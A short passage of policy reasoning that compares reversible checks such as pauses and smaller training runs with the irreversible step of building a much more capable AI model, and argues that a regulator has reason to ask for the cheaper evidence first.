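Some of these checks are more dangerous than others. A company has to pause to learn what its rivals do when it pauses, but it can resume work if the pause achieves nothing. The delay harms people waiting for a treatment, though the company can limit that harm by keeping the pause short. To learn for certain how a much more capable model behaves, somebody has to build it, and a serious failure may be impossible to undo. So when both kinds of evidence are missing, a regulator has good reason to ask for evidence from pauses, smaller runs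 and narrow tools before it lets anyone build the larger model.
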